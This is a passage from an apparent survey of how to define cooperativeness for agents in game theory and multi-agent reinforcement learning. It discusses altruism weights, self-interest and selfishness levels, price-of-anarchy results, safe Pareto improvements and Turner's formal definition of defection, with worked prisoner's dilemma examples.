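| α needed to cooperate with a defector | 1/4 | no α is enough | −1/4 |
| Self-interest level | 0.6 | none | 2/3 |
| Selfishness level | 2 | 0 | 1 |

### Inequity aversion

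An agent may care about the gap between its payoff and its partner's rather than the partner's payoff itself. A common formula subtracts from the agent's own payoff *a* times the gap when the agent is behind, or *b* times the gap when it is ahead, where *a* and *b* are not negative.

In the prisoner's dilemma, defecting against a cooperator puts the agent 5 points ahead and is worth 5 − 5b, while cooperating is worth 3, so cooperating is at least as good when b ≥ 0.4. Against a defector, cooperating is worth −5a and defecting is worth 1, so the agent defects however large a is. An inequity-averse agent with b above 0.4 does what it expects its partner to do, even in a single round, and two such agents are in effect playing a stag hunt.

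The formula gives the partner's payoff a positive weight when the agent is ahead and a negative weight when the agent is behind, so a single altruism weight α cannot represent it.

*Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a version for learning agents in which an agent loses reward when it earns less than the average. This penalty, the spiteful half of the formula, can help sustain cooperation in a group whose members can punish one another. When one agent gains by acting selfishly, the others fall below the average and so have a motive to punish it.

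### One threshold under several names

Two measures of how hard it is to get cooperation in a game are closely related to α. Willis and colleagues imagine that the players sign a contract before the game. Each keeps a share s of its own reward and divides the rest equally among the others. With n players, player i ends up with

s × (own reward) + (1 − s)/(n − 1) × (sum of the others' rewards).

The self-interest level is the largest s at which cooperation is every player's best choice, whatever the others do. In the prisoner's dilemma it is 0.6, because a player who defects against a cooperator then keeps 3 of its 5 points, the same as it would get by cooperating.

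Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, give each player a bonus equal to a fraction of joint welfare. The selfishness level is the smallest fraction at which some outcome with the highest joint welfare becomes a Nash equilibrium. It equals a player's gain from deviating from that outcome, divided by the group's loss. In a prisoner's dilemma where a player who defects from mutual cooperation gains 2 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, the selfishness level is 2.

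Both numbers correspond to α = 2/3. Multiplying an objective by a positive number doesn't change an agent's choices, so only the ratio of the weight on the partner's payoff to the weight on the agent's own payoff matters. In the two-player contract that ratio is (1 − s)/s, which is 2/3 when s is 0.6. In Apt and Schäfer's formula the total includes the player's own payoff, so if the fraction is f, the player's own payoff has weight 1 + f and the partner's has weight f. The ratio is then f/(1 + f), which is 2/3 when f is 2. Apt and Schäfer also convert their measure into other formulas that researchers have used, including the two at the bottom of this table.

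| What the agent maximises | Threshold in the prisoner's dilemma |
|---|---|
| own payoff + α × partner's payoff | α = 2/3 |
| s × own payoff + (1 − s) × partner's payoff | s = 0.6 |
| own payoff + f × total | f = 2 |
| (1 − β) × own payoff + β × average payoff | β = 0.8 |
| (1 − δ) × own payoff + δ × partner's payoff | δ = 0.4 |

An "altruism level of 0.4" may therefore mean different things in different papers. Two of the scales also run in opposite directions, since a game where cooperation is hard to achieve has a low self-interest level but a high selfishness level.

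The two measures agree on the prisoner's dilemma only because cooperating with a cooperator takes more altruism there than cooperating with a defector. In the stag hunt above, mutual cooperation has the highest total payoff and is already an equilibrium, so the selfishness level is 0. But the self-interest level doesn't exist, because no amount of altruism makes it worthwhile to hunt stag alone. Willis and colleagues use a stag hunt in which two hare hunters get 1 each instead of 3. That game's selfishness level is also 0, but its self-interest level is 2/3.

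Unlike α, these levels describe a game rather than an agent. Apt and Schäfer call theirs a measure of the players' "willingness to cooperate", which is misleading, because one can calculate it from the payoffs without knowing who will play. The prisoner's dilemma has a self-interest level of 0.6 whoever plays it. To predict what an agent will do, one has to compare its α with the game's threshold.

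Thresholds of this kind can show what makes cooperation difficult. In a public goods game, each player decides how much to put into a common fund, which a central authority multiplies and divides equally among the players. If there are four players and the multiplier is 2, contributing a point leaves the contributor half a point worse off and gives each of the other three half a point, so a player contributes once α reaches 1/3. The threshold rises towards 1/2 as players are added and falls as the multiplier increases. Apt and Schäfer point out that people in experiments also contribute less in larger groups and more when the multiplier is higher.

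### Estimating the level in Markov games

A Markov game has too many policies to list and compare by payoff, so Willis and colleagues (2025) estimate the self-interest level by training agents. They use three games from Melting Pot, a collection of test environments for groups of learning agents.

- **Commons Harvest:** Seven agents collect apples from six patches. Apples grow back faster when more of them remain in a patch, and a patch that the agents have emptied never recovers.
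- **Clean Up:** Seven agents collect apples that grow only if the agents keep a river clean. No apples grow once pollution reaches 40%.
- **Externality Mushrooms:** Five agents eat mushrooms of different colours. A red one gives 1 point to the eater, a green one gives 2 points shared among everyone, and a blue one gives 3 points shared among everyone except the eater. An orange one destroys red mushrooms.

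Training began with a single agent, and the researchers added the others one at a time, with each learning only from its own reward. They then made the agents share their rewards and lowered s in steps. At first an agent's own reward counted 20 times as much as a co-player's, and by the end the two counted equally. Each step lasted 9,000 episodes, or 18 million moves, and the researchers repeated the procedure with five random seeds.

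Starting from selfish policies makes the test harder. If agents that have learned to be selfish still switch to cooperation at some s, learning probably leads to cooperation at that s from any starting point. The researchers took the largest s at which the group's total reward was not statistically worse than the best total across all values of s.

| | Self-interest level | Equivalent α |
|---|---|---|
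| Commons Harvest | at least 0.29, below 0.33 | above 0.33, at most 0.4 |
| Clean Up | at least 0.25, below 0.29 | above 0.4, at most 0.5 |
| Externality Mushrooms | none | none |

Commons Harvest requires a lower α than the prisoner's dilemma, even though its self-interest level is also much lower (0.29 compared with 0.6). Each agent in Commons Harvest divides the remaining 0.71 among six others, so each of them gets about 0.12. The ratio of 0.12 to 0.29 gives an α of about 0.4, compared with 2/3 in the prisoner's dilemma.

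In Commons Harvest, the average total rose abruptly from 295 at s = 0.33 to 540 at s = 0.29. The difference between the two games' estimates is less certain. In Clean Up, the total at s = 0.29 was lower than the best total (p = 0.06), which counted as worse because the researchers had set their cut-off at 0.1. With the more common cut-off of 0.05, both games would have had the same estimate.

Externality Mushrooms was not a social dilemma, because the group did best when one agent used the policy labelled as defection. Eating a mushroom makes more of the same colour grow, so even a selfish agent gains in the long run by eating green ones, since the other agents will later eat the new green ones too. Agents that trained in the full group from the start did not learn this and ate almost only red mushrooms. An observer who inferred their values from what they ate would have mistaken this failure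 to learn for selfishness.

The estimates depend on the training method in other ways. Willis and colleagues found that agents trained without ever having met another agent learned to cooperate even at an s slightly above the estimated level, although more slowly. Full cooperation also means only the highest total reward that the learners achieved. In Commons Harvest, that total was less than a single trained agent could collect alone, so with rewards shared equally, all seven agents would have received more if six had left the harvesting to one.

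Apt and Schäfer find an infinite selfishness level for the tragedy of the commons, whereas the level for Commons Harvest is finite, because the two results use different standards. Apt and Schäfer require the exact optimum, in a game where players can adjust how much of the resource they take by tiny amounts. At the optimum, taking a tiny amount more benefits the taker and has almost no effect on the total, so any agent that favours itself even slightly will take more. Willis and colleagues accept any total that is statistically as good as the best, which an α well below 1 can achieve.

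### Altruism towards fair outcomes

Maximising the sum of payoffs can leave some players with nothing. Xu, Braud and colleagues (2026), in *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games*, replace each payoff with its logarithm, so that an agent maximises

log(own payoff) + α × (sum of the logs of the others' payoffs).

When payoffs are measured in logarithms, doubling a payoff of 1 counts as much as doubling a payoff of 10, which favours players who have little. In the prisoner's dilemma and chicken, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium when α reaches (log T − log R)/(log R − log S).

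This formula doesn't work for the prisoner's dilemma above, because S is 0 and zero has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.29, while adding 10 gives 0.55. The ordinary altruist's threshold is 2/3 either way. Multiplying all of one player's payoffs by ten doesn't change the choices of an altruist that uses logarithms, although it would change those of an ordinary one. Using logarithms thus removes the need for a common unit, but it requires a meaningful zero for each player.

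Xu and colleagues trained seven agents in Clean Up with α = 1, once with the logarithmic objective and once with the plain sum. With the logarithmic objective, the group collected about 120 apples per episode, divided fairly evenly. With the plain sum, it collected about 40, and two agents got nearly all of them while the others cleaned the river or did nothing.

The researchers conclude that fairness sustains cooperation where maximising the sum fails, but their result shows only that these agents failed to learn how to maximise the sum, not that maximising it leads to a bad outcome. The second group's objective was to collect as many apples as possible, and it would have collected more by copying the first group. Training was short, at 300,000 steps, and the researchers suggest that stronger learning algorithms would improve the comparison.

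When they also varied α with the logarithmic objective, groups trained with the more stable of their two algorithms collected the most apples at α = 0.7 and the fewest at α = 1. Willis and colleagues likewise got their best results by training agents at the self-interest level instead of giving them all the same team reward. Both papers suggest that an agent learns less from a shared reward because much of it doesn't depend on what the agent did. A designer who wants high joint welfare may therefore do better to train agents with an α below 1.

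### Altruists who fail to coordinate

In a game called the battle of the sexes, two people want to spend the evening together but prefer different events. Apt and Schäfer give these payoffs, with Row's first:

| | Column chooses F | Column chooses B |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses F | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses B | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |

Suppose each player cares only about the other's payoff. Row now wants both to choose B, because that gives Column 2, and Column wants both to choose F. If each goes to the event the other prefers, they miss each other and both get 0. The same happens when two selfish players each insist on their own favourite, because caring only about the other's payoff just swaps which event each player wants.

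A defender can reply that this case is extreme because these players give their own payoffs no weight. With α = 1, both players value the two meetings equally, but they still have to choose the same event, and if each tosses a coin they will miss each other half the time. The selfishness level of this game is 0 because both meetings are equilibria with the highest total payoff. Neither α nor the selfishness level helps the players choose between the two meetings.

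Whether this counts against the definition depends on what "cooperative" should cover. If it includes skill at reaching agreement, α leaves out something important, and the Cooperative AI Foundation treats altruism and cooperativeness as different properties. If it covers only what an agent wants, two altruists who fail to coordinate are still cooperative, just unlucky or unskilled.

### When altruism makes equilibria worse

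Altruism can also stabilise bad outcomes. Suppose that two players each choose one of two facilities, one costing 1 and the other 4, and that everyone who uses a facility shares its cost equally. If both use the expensive one, each pays 2. A selfish player would switch to the cheaper one and pay 1, leaving the other to pay the full 4. A player with α = 1/2 counts staying as a cost of 2 + ½ × 2 = 3 and switching as 1 + ½ × 4 = 3. Such a player gains nothing by switching, so both may go on paying a total of 4 when they could pay a total of 1 by sharing the cheaper facility.

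This is the two-player case of an example by Chen and colleagues. They measure the harm by the price of anarchy, the total cost in the worst equilibrium divided by the lowest possible total cost. In cost-sharing games with n players who all have the same α, this ratio can reach n/(1 − α). With two players, the maximum is 2 if both are selfish (α = 0) and 4 if α = 1/2, and it grows without limit as α approaches 1.

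*The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games* (Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, 2010) studies games such as traffic, in which a route becomes slower as more players use it. In Chen and colleagues' restatement of the result, the highest possible price of anarchy is (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) when delays rise linearly with the number of users. It rises from 2.5 for selfish players (α = 0) to 3 for players with α = 1.

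These figures describe the worst equilibrium of the worst game, and altruism can have the opposite effect in other games. If every player picks one machine from the same set and delays are linear, the bound falls from 4/3 to 1 as α rises from 0 to 1. The best equilibrium also tends to improve with altruism. When everyone has α = 1, the outcome with the lowest total cost is always an equilibrium, because no player can reduce the total by changing strategy. But as in the battle of the sexes, altruists may be stuck in a worse equilibrium that none of them can improve alone.

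Mixing altruists with selfish players can also cause harm. Brown (2020), in *Partial Altruism is Worse than Complete Selfishness in Nonatomic Congestion Games*, studied traffic with so many drivers that no single one noticeably affects the delays. If delays are linear and half the traffic is altruistic, the total delay can be up to 1.5 times what it would be if everyone were selfish.

A small example comes very close to that limit. Road A always takes 59 minutes and road C always takes 30. Road B's delay is proportional to its traffic, and it takes 30 minutes when half of all drivers use it. The first half of the drivers can use A or B, and the second half can use B or C. If all of them are selfish, the first half take B, the second half take C, and every trip takes 30 minutes.

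Now suppose the first half become altruists with α = 1. A driver on B spends 30 minutes and adds another 30 in total to other people's journeys, so an altruist prefers to spend 59 minutes on A. The selfish drivers then move from C to B until B takes 30 minutes again. The altruists nearly double their own journey times without saving anyone any time, and the average rises to 44.5 minutes. If the second half were also altruists, they would stay on C and the average would return to about 30 minutes.

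This example relies on some drivers not having access to some roads. According to earlier work that Brown cites, altruists never make traffic worse when the roads all run in parallel and every driver can use any of them. The altruists in the example also mistakenly treat the other drivers' routes as fixed, but a selfish driver takes every place that they give up on B. An altruist who foresaw this would have stayed on B. How much good an agent does therefore depends on how well it predicts others' responses as well as on α.

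### Exploitation

An agent with α above 2/3 cooperates in a single prisoner's dilemma even with a partner that is certain to defect. Defectors eventually replace agents that always cooperate, as in the population described in the previous section.

However, a high α does not require unconditional cooperation in repeated play. Suppose an agent with α = 1 has a partner that will defect until the agent punishes it once, and will then always cooperate. Punishing lowers the total payoff in that round from 5 to 2, a loss of 3. Mutual cooperation then raises the total from 5 to 6 in each later round, so the agent prefers to punish if more than three rounds remain afterwards. Against a partner that will always defect, the agent keeps cooperating and gets 0 each round.

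Reward exchange provides some protection even then. At s = 0.6, the players have the same incentives as two altruists with α = 2/3, but they transfer points, so a lone defector keeps 3 of its 5 points and the cooperator receives the other 2. Reward exchange requires a binding contract, which some players won't want to sign. Willis and colleagues point out that in chicken, a player who expects the other to swerve can get 4 without a contract but only 3 under one that makes both players swerve.

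Another solution is to let an agent's concern for its partner depend on how the partner behaves. Chen and colleagues mention models of reciprocity in which players form beliefs about one another. Such an agent could value a cooperator's payoff and stop valuing a defector's. That would make it harder to exploit, but a single α would no longer be enough to predict what it does, because an observer would need to know how its weight changes from one partner to another.

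## Cooperativeness as seeking Pareto improvements

A third definition counts an agent as cooperative if it looks for Pareto improvements, proposes them, and accepts them when others propose them. These are separate abilities, since an agent may accept every good offer and never think of one itself. This definition avoids two problems with altruism weights, which need a common unit to add one player's payoff to another's and, when high, can leave an agent with nothing against a constant defector.

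The best argument for this definition is that almost anyone could agree to it. It doesn't require comparing one player's payoffs with another's, and it doesn't require sacrifice, because an agent that accepts only Pareto improvements never ends up below its starting point. Companies or governments with opposed interests could therefore all build such agents. The definition still excludes some agents, such as a spiteful one that blocks a change because it helps only the other player. However, it considers only the players in the payoff table, so the two robbers' silence counts as a Pareto improvement regardless of its effect on the bank.

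Moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation leaves neither player worse off, but a player who cooperates alone does lose. The players therefore need some way to make each one's cooperation depend on the other's. Repeated play is one way. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021) uses another, taken from earlier work, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's program. If both submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", the programs cooperate. Neither player gains by submitting a different program, because the other player's program would then defect and the player who switched would earn at most 1.

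### Where improvement starts from

An outcome is Pareto optimal if no Pareto improvement on it exists. In the prisoner's dilemma, three of the four outcomes are Pareto optimal, including the two in which one player exploits the other. A player who aims only for Pareto optimality can therefore achieve it by defecting against a cooperator. Because Pareto optimality alone doesn't distinguish cooperation from exploitation, a definition of cooperativeness also needs a baseline from which to measure improvements.

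| Starting point | Average payoffs (Row, Column) | Is mutual cooperation a Pareto improvement? |
|---|---|---|
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | yes |
| Both choose by tossing a coin | 2.25, 2.25 | yes |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 2.5, 2.5 | yes |
| Row always exploits Column | 5, 0 | no, Row loses 2 |

In the last case, Row can refuse to stop exploiting Column without ever refusing a Pareto improvement.

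Even when players start from mutual defection, one can propose a very unequal improvement. Suppose Row proposes a three-round cycle in which both players cooperate in one round and only Row defects in the other two. Row would average 4.33 per round and Column 1, which leaves Column no worse off than under mutual defection. The cycle is therefore a Pareto improvement, and it is also Pareto optimal. Row could propose this cycle, refuse to discuss anything else, and still satisfy the definition's requirement to propose improvements.

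An agent may also be able to choose the starting point by making a threat. In chicken, a driver who has thrown away the steering wheel can tell the other driver that swerving will give them 1, while crashing will give them 0. Swerving is then an improvement, but the other driver would have got 3 if both had swerved.

The most natural starting point is whatever would have happened without an agreement, but the players may not know what that is. Chicken has two equilibria in which exactly one driver swerves, and a third in which each swerves half the time and gets 2 on average. If both swerve, each gets 3, which is a Pareto improvement on the third equilibrium but not on the other two. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, point out that each driver may expect only the other to swerve. Each then expects 4, and no agreement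 can give both of them that much, so none looks like an improvement to both. A driver who expects something worse also has a reason to claim to expect 4.

### When both want a different improvement

Most work on cooperation in learning agents uses games with one obvious cooperative outcome. Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, study bargaining problems, which have several Pareto-optimal equilibria that the players rank differently. One of their examples is a lopsided version of the battle of the sexes:

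| | Column chooses B | Column chooses S |
|---|---|---|
| Row chooses B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Row chooses S | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both meetings are Pareto improvements on missing each other, and a reasonable principle supports each. Meeting at B gives the higher total, 5 instead of 4, while meeting at S gives more to the worse-off player, 2 instead of 1. A third principle, due to Nash, maximises the product of the two players' gains over what they get if they fail to agree. It favours a shared coin toss between the meetings, which gives Row an average of 3 and Column an average of 1.5, for a product of 4.5 instead of the 4 from either meeting alone. Like the logarithmic objective in the previous section, Nash's principle needs no common unit, but it does depend on what the players get if they fail to agree.

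Suppose Row's designers trained it to maximise the total payoff and Column's designers trained it to favour the worse-off player. Row chooses B, Column chooses S, and both get 0. Stastny and colleagues call this failure normative disagreement, meaning that the agents follow incompatible principles for choosing among mutually beneficial outcomes. Selfishness doesn't explain it, because the agents would also have failed to meet if their designers had swapped principles, with each agent choosing the meeting that the other prefers.

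To test how much this matters, agents were trained separately and then paired. They usually cooperated in two games with a single cooperative outcome, one of which was the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In two bargaining games, pairs that followed the same principle did slightly worse than agents trained together, and pairs that followed different principles did much worse.

The researchers then gave agents a set of acceptable principles instead of one. When such an agent notices that its partner is following a different principle, it picks again at random from its own set, and it punishes only behaviour that it classes as defection. Coordination then failed only when the two agents' sets had no principle in common. But a flexible agent can end up giving way to a less flexible partner. For example, an agent that accepts either the highest total payoff or a more equal split ends up with the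 more equal split whenever its partner accepts nothing else. An agent that accepts every Pareto improvement is even more flexible, so a stubborn partner can always get its favourite outcome.

A designer could rule out some demands in advance. Stastny and colleagues describe a game with two Pareto-optimal equilibria, one paying the players 15 and 10 and the other paying them 1 and 11. They call the second unreasonable because no impartial principle, meaning one that gives the same verdict if the players swap places, would choose it. Ruling out such equilibria removes the worst demands but leaves B and S in the game above. It also adds a standard of fairness to the definition, which was appealing because it didn't need one.

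### Safe Pareto improvements

Oesterheld and Conitzer found a way for players to improve on the default without predicting it and without agreeing on what is fair. In their main example, two countries want the same desert, and each appoints a representative to decide what to do. A representative can demand the desert or refrain, and can send an army or not. A country with an army gets 5 against a country without one, which gets −5, so sending an army is always the better choice. The other payoffs, with the first country's first, are as follows:

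| | Both send armies | Neither sends an army | Neither sends an army: payoffs the representatives should pursue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | 1, 1 | −3, −3 |
| Only the first demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only the second demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The improvement works in four steps:

1. By default, each country tells its representative to play the game as well as possible. Both send armies, and if both also demand the desert, there is a war.
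2. The countries instead tell their representatives to leave the armies at home and to treat a clash of demands as if it were as bad as war. Each instruction applies only if the other country gives the matching one.
3. The representatives now face the same payoffs as in the armed game, so they make the same demands as before.
4. If those demands clash, each country gets 1 instead of −3. In every other case, each gets what it would have got anyway.

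A new game is a safe Pareto improvement on the original if every player is certain to do at least as well in it. The countries don't need to know how likely war was or who would have backed down.

The guarantee depends on two assumptions about the representatives. First, they never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions doesn't change how they play. Second, they play games with the same structure in the same way. Two games have the same structure if one becomes the other after renaming actions, multiplying each player's payoffs by a positive number and adding a constant. Game theorists rarely question the first assumption. The second is less secure, since people often coordinate on an outcome because its name or context makes it stand out, and Oesterheld and Conitzer leave context out of their model. The representatives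 must also follow their instructions faithfully, because one who remembers that a clash is now harmless might demand more.

Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the countries cannot assign probabilities to what their representatives will do. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, ask whether players who do assign such probabilities would still want such an arrangement. Their players submit programs that can read each other. A renegotiating program works out what both sides' default programs would do. If the result is inefficient and both programs name the same improvement on it, they carry out that improvement. Otherwise they keep to the defaults.

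In one example, two AI assistants schedule a meeting for their users. The first slot is worth 3 to the first user and 1 to the second, the second slot is worth 1 and 3, and the third is worth 1 to each. If the assistants fail to agree, both users get 0, which happens when each assistant accepts only its own user's favourite slot. If both assistants' programs switch to the third slot whenever their choices differ, both users get 1.

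DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions about beliefs, players always weakly prefer programs that guarantee each player at least the lowest payoff that player gets in any efficient outcome. In the scheduling game this payoff is 1, which is also what a user gets by giving in completely. So the result limits how much players lose when negotiation fails, but doesn't guarantee them a good deal. In the prisoner's dilemma it would guarantee nothing, because a player's lowest payoff in an efficient outcome is 0, which the player gets when exploited.

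One assumption is that nobody expects a partner to punish them for being willing to renegotiate. A research agenda from the Center on Long-Term Risk, where DiGiovanni and colleagues worked, treats this as an open question. If a clash of demands does less harm, each side has a reason to demand more, just as insured people may take more risks. The agenda proposes that an agent should make the same demands it would have made if its partner had refused to take part. It also discusses what Oesterheld has called a gap in the justification for these schemes. A safe Pareto improvement is certain to beat the default, but that doesn't explain why players should choose it over some third option, so the choice of default still matters.

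Later papers have broadened the idea. *Choosing What Game to Play without Selecting Equilibria* (2025) applies it to someone choosing which game others will play, for example whether Alice and Bob play chicken or receive $5 each. In *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025), Sauerberg and Oesterheld study commitments that players can verify afterwards. Some of these use token games, in which moves have no effect by themselves, but the players have committed in advance to what they will do after each combination of moves.

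One of their schemes brings in an outsider, and it works in the chicken game used above if the payoffs are amounts of money. The drivers agree that both will actually swerve, which pays 3 each. Each then writes down "swerve" or "straight", and they divide the money so that each gets the ordinary chicken payoff for the written moves. If both write "straight", each gets 0 and 6 is left over. If only one does, 1 is left over, and if neither does, nothing is. Before writing their moves, they sell the outsider the right to the leftover money. A buyer who expects each driver to write "straight" half the time, independently of the other, values it at ¼ × 6 + ½ × 1 = 2. If the buyer pays that much and the drivers split it equally, each driver gets 1 more than the ordinary chicken payoff in every outcome, while the buyer bears the risk that less than 2 will be left over.

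Sauerberg and Oesterheld also generated 50,000 random two-player games of each size from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9. Safe Pareto improvements through token games were much more common, and larger on average, when players could pay each other. But payments require something that players can transfer and value at the same rate, a common unit that the Pareto criterion doesn't need. A game may also have several safe Pareto improvements, and the players may disagree about which to use. Payments tended to make this second bargaining problem harder.

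A player who adopts one of these schemes makes the same demands as before and gives up nothing. The player is now more cooperative by the Pareto definition, even if its altruism weight is still zero.

### Compatible agents and cooperative equilibrium

Two formal definitions combine the Pareto criterion with equilibrium. Loftin, Çelikok and Oliehoek (2023), in *Towards a Unifying Model of Rationality in Multiagent Systems*, define when two learning agents in a repeated game are compatible. They first pick out the Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria of a single round, meaning the equilibria that no other equilibrium beats for both players. Two agents are compatible if, with high probability, there is such an equilibrium s for which at least one player satisfies

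payoff in s − average payoff over the match ≤ ε,

where ε is a small tolerance.

In the B and S game above, two agents that keep choosing different actions fail this test, as they should. In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual defection is the only equilibrium, so there is no better one, and two agents that always defect are compatible.

Loftin and colleagues call an agent socially intelligent if it is compatible with itself and consistent. In one version of the definition, an agent is consistent if it earns nearly as much as the best single action would have earned against its partner's actual moves. In the prisoner's dilemma, two agents that always cooperate with each other fail this requirement, because each gets 3 per round and defecting against the same moves would have earned 5. Constant defectors therefore count as socially intelligent, while any agent that steadily cooperates with its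 own copy does not. This is less odd given that the definition is meant to describe the self-interested learners that an AI system may meet and should be able to work with, but it sets too low a bar for defining a cooperative agent.

*Cooperative Equilibrium beyond Social Dilemmas* (Capraro, Polukarov and colleagues, 2018) excludes mutual defection. In its theory, each player compares the payoffs it can expect from acting alone and from acting as a team, allowing for the chance that the other player abandons the team. A game is Pareto solvable if the same arrangement is best for both players. The players then consider only combinations of policies that give each of them at least the value that arrangement has for them, and a cooperative equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium of this restricted game.

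With the payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, acting alone is worth 1 to each player. A team would aim for mutual cooperation. The estimated chance of desertion is the gain from deserting divided by the sum of that gain and the loss if the other player deserts too. Both are 2, so the chance is ½, and acting as a team is worth ½ × 3 + ½ × 0 = 1.5. This is better for both players than acting alone, so the game is Pareto solvable. In its cooperative equilibrium, each player cooperates about 18% of the time and expects 1.5, because cooperating any less would push the other player below 1.5. This is a Pareto improvement on mutual defection, but only a quarter of the gain that mutual cooperation would bring.

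Capraro and colleagues want to predict what people do, and they tested the theory on the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split a sum of money, and if the recipient rejects the proposal, both get nothing. The theory predicts that people will offer a quarter of the money plus whatever they would give away in a second game. In that game, the proposer starts with three quarters of the money, the recipient starts with the rest, and the recipient can't refuse a gift. In an online experiment with 40 cents at stake, about 80% of participants fitted the prediction. The rest offered an equal split when the recipient could refuse and gave nothing when the recipient couldn't. The experiment supports the theory as a description of how people play for small sums, but it doesn't show that artificial agents should behave the same way.

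### Measuring the gain

Stastny and colleagues score a pair of agents by the share of the available gain that they realise. For a given principle, such as the highest total, the score is

(value achieved − value if cooperation fails) / (highest possible value − value if cooperation fails).

They calculate this for each of several principles and keep the highest score, so that agents aren't penalised for choosing one reasonable principle over another.

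In the prisoner's dilemma, the total payoff is 2 under mutual defection and at most 6, so the score for the total is (total − 2)/4. A stricter measure would divide each player's gain over mutual defection by the 2 points each would gain from mutual cooperation, and use the lower result.

| Behaviour | Average payoffs | Share of the gain in the total | Lower of the two players' shares |
|---|---|---|---|
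| Both always cooperate | 3, 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Row's three-round cycle | 4.33, 1 | 0.83 | 0 |
| They take turns exploiting each other | 2.5, 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Row always exploits Column | 5, 0 | 0.75 | −0.5 |
| Both choose by tossing a coin | 2.25, 2.25 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Both always defect | 1, 1 | 0 | 0 |

The share of the total is the same whether one player always exploits the other or they take turns. The stricter measure distinguishes the two cases, and its negative score means that a player ended up below the starting point. It also doesn't need a common unit, because it divides each player's gain by another of that player's gains. But it requires agreement on which outcome counts as full success. Mutual cooperation is the obvious choice in this game, whereas in a bargaining problem the players disagree about which outcome that should be.

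Both measures describe a pair of agents, so an agent that keeps offering mutual cooperation to a partner that always refuses would score 0 or less. To assess one agent, a tester could fix the default outcome and script the partner's offers, then count how many Pareto improvements the agent accepts and how often it proposes one. The Center on Long-Term Risk plans similar tests of whether a language model suggests a safe Pareto improvement where one is clearly advisable, and whether it recommends commitments that would rule one out.

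## Cooperativeness as effect on joint welfare

Under the Pareto definition, a player who always exploits its partner can refuse to stop without counting as uncooperative, because stopping would leave that player worse off. A definition based on joint welfare can count the exploitation as uncooperative, since it lowers the players' total payoff from 6 to 5. On this view, cooperating means not gaining at the group's expense. An observer can apply this test to any game whose payoffs can be compared across players, without labelling the moves in advance or knowing what the agent wants.

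The idea goes back at least to the 1970s. Dawes (1974), in *Formal Models of Dilemmas in Social Decision-Making*, describes ten people who each graze a 1,000-pound bull on a shared pasture. If one of them adds a second bull, every bull's weight drops to 900 pounds. That owner now has 1,800 pounds of cattle instead of 1,000, but the whole herd weighs 9,900 pounds instead of 10,000.

Dawes turned this into a game for N players. Each defector receives a bonus d, and all N players equally share the resulting fine of d + λ. By defecting, a player gains d − (d + λ)/N and costs the group λ. With three players, a bonus of $2 and a fine of $3, a defector gains $1 and the group loses $1. With thirty players, the defector gains $1.90 and the group still loses $1, so defection is more tempting in a larger group even though it does no more harm.

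### Turner's definition

Dawes's conditions apply when every player has the same two choices and the same payoffs. Alex Turner's *What counts as defection?* (2020) extends the idea to any game with a finite number of players and actions. Turner credits Michael Dennis with the formal definition, Abram Demski with the non-negative weights, and Andrew Critch with suggesting this direction.

The definition starts from a set of policies s, one for each player, and a weight w for each player, which may be zero but not negative. Player i's action a is a defection against s if it meets two conditions while everyone else keeps to s:

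1. **Personal gain:** Pᵢ(a, s₋ᵢ) > Pᵢ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)
2. **Social loss:** Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(a, s₋ᵢ) < Σⱼ wⱼPⱼ(sᵢ, s₋ᵢ)

Here Pⱼ is player j's expected payoff, sᵢ is player i's policy in s, and s₋ᵢ denotes the other players' policies. In words, the action gives player i a higher expected payoff than following s would, but lowers the weighted sum of everyone's payoffs. The players cooperate when they follow s despite an opportunity to defect.

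The definition does not specify the reference policies or the weights. The reference policies could be what the players usually do, what they have agreed to do, or what would be best for the group. Turner suggests that the weights might reflect a social agreement or the result of bargaining. Equal weights give the ordinary sum, and the examples below use them unless stated otherwise.

In a two-player game, a defection is a move that benefits a selfish player but that an altruist would reject, if the altruist's altruism weight α equals the partner's welfare weight divided by the player's own. When the welfare weights are equal, α = 1.

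### Where defection is impossible

Turner lists four results, each of which follows quickly from the two conditions.

- **Players with identical payoffs cannot defect.** Whatever raises one player's payoff raises everyone's, so the weighted sum cannot fall.
- **Players in a constant-sum game cannot defect if the weights are equal.** One player's gain is always the others' loss, so the sum never changes.
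- **Nobody can defect against a Nash equilibrium.** No player can gain by changing its own policy alone, so the first condition fails.
- **A Pareto improvement is never a defection.** Nobody loses, so the weighted sum cannot fall.

The first and last results depend on Demski's proposal. If Row had a weight of 1 and Column a weight of −1, a change that gave Row 1 point and Column 2 points would lower the weighted sum, so a Pareto improvement could count as a defection.

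Joel Leibo, one of the researchers behind Gathering, pointed out that the first two results formalise the proverb "all's fair in love and war". They fit the earlier observation that cooperation is mostly an issue in mixed-motive games. But an awkward consequence of the second result is that Row does not defect by taking 5 points from Column, as long as the total stays the same. Row also does not defect by gaining 10 points while Column loses 9, even without compensating Column. Giving Column a higher weight would change both verdicts, but someone would have to justify that weight.

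### Three prisoner's dilemmas

In the running prisoner's dilemma, a player who defects from mutual cooperation raises its own payoff from 3 to 5 and lowers the total from 6 to 5, so this is a defection in Turner's sense. If the two payoffs are weighted unequally, it remains one as long as the partner's weight is more than 2/3 of the player's own, which matches the altruism threshold found earlier.

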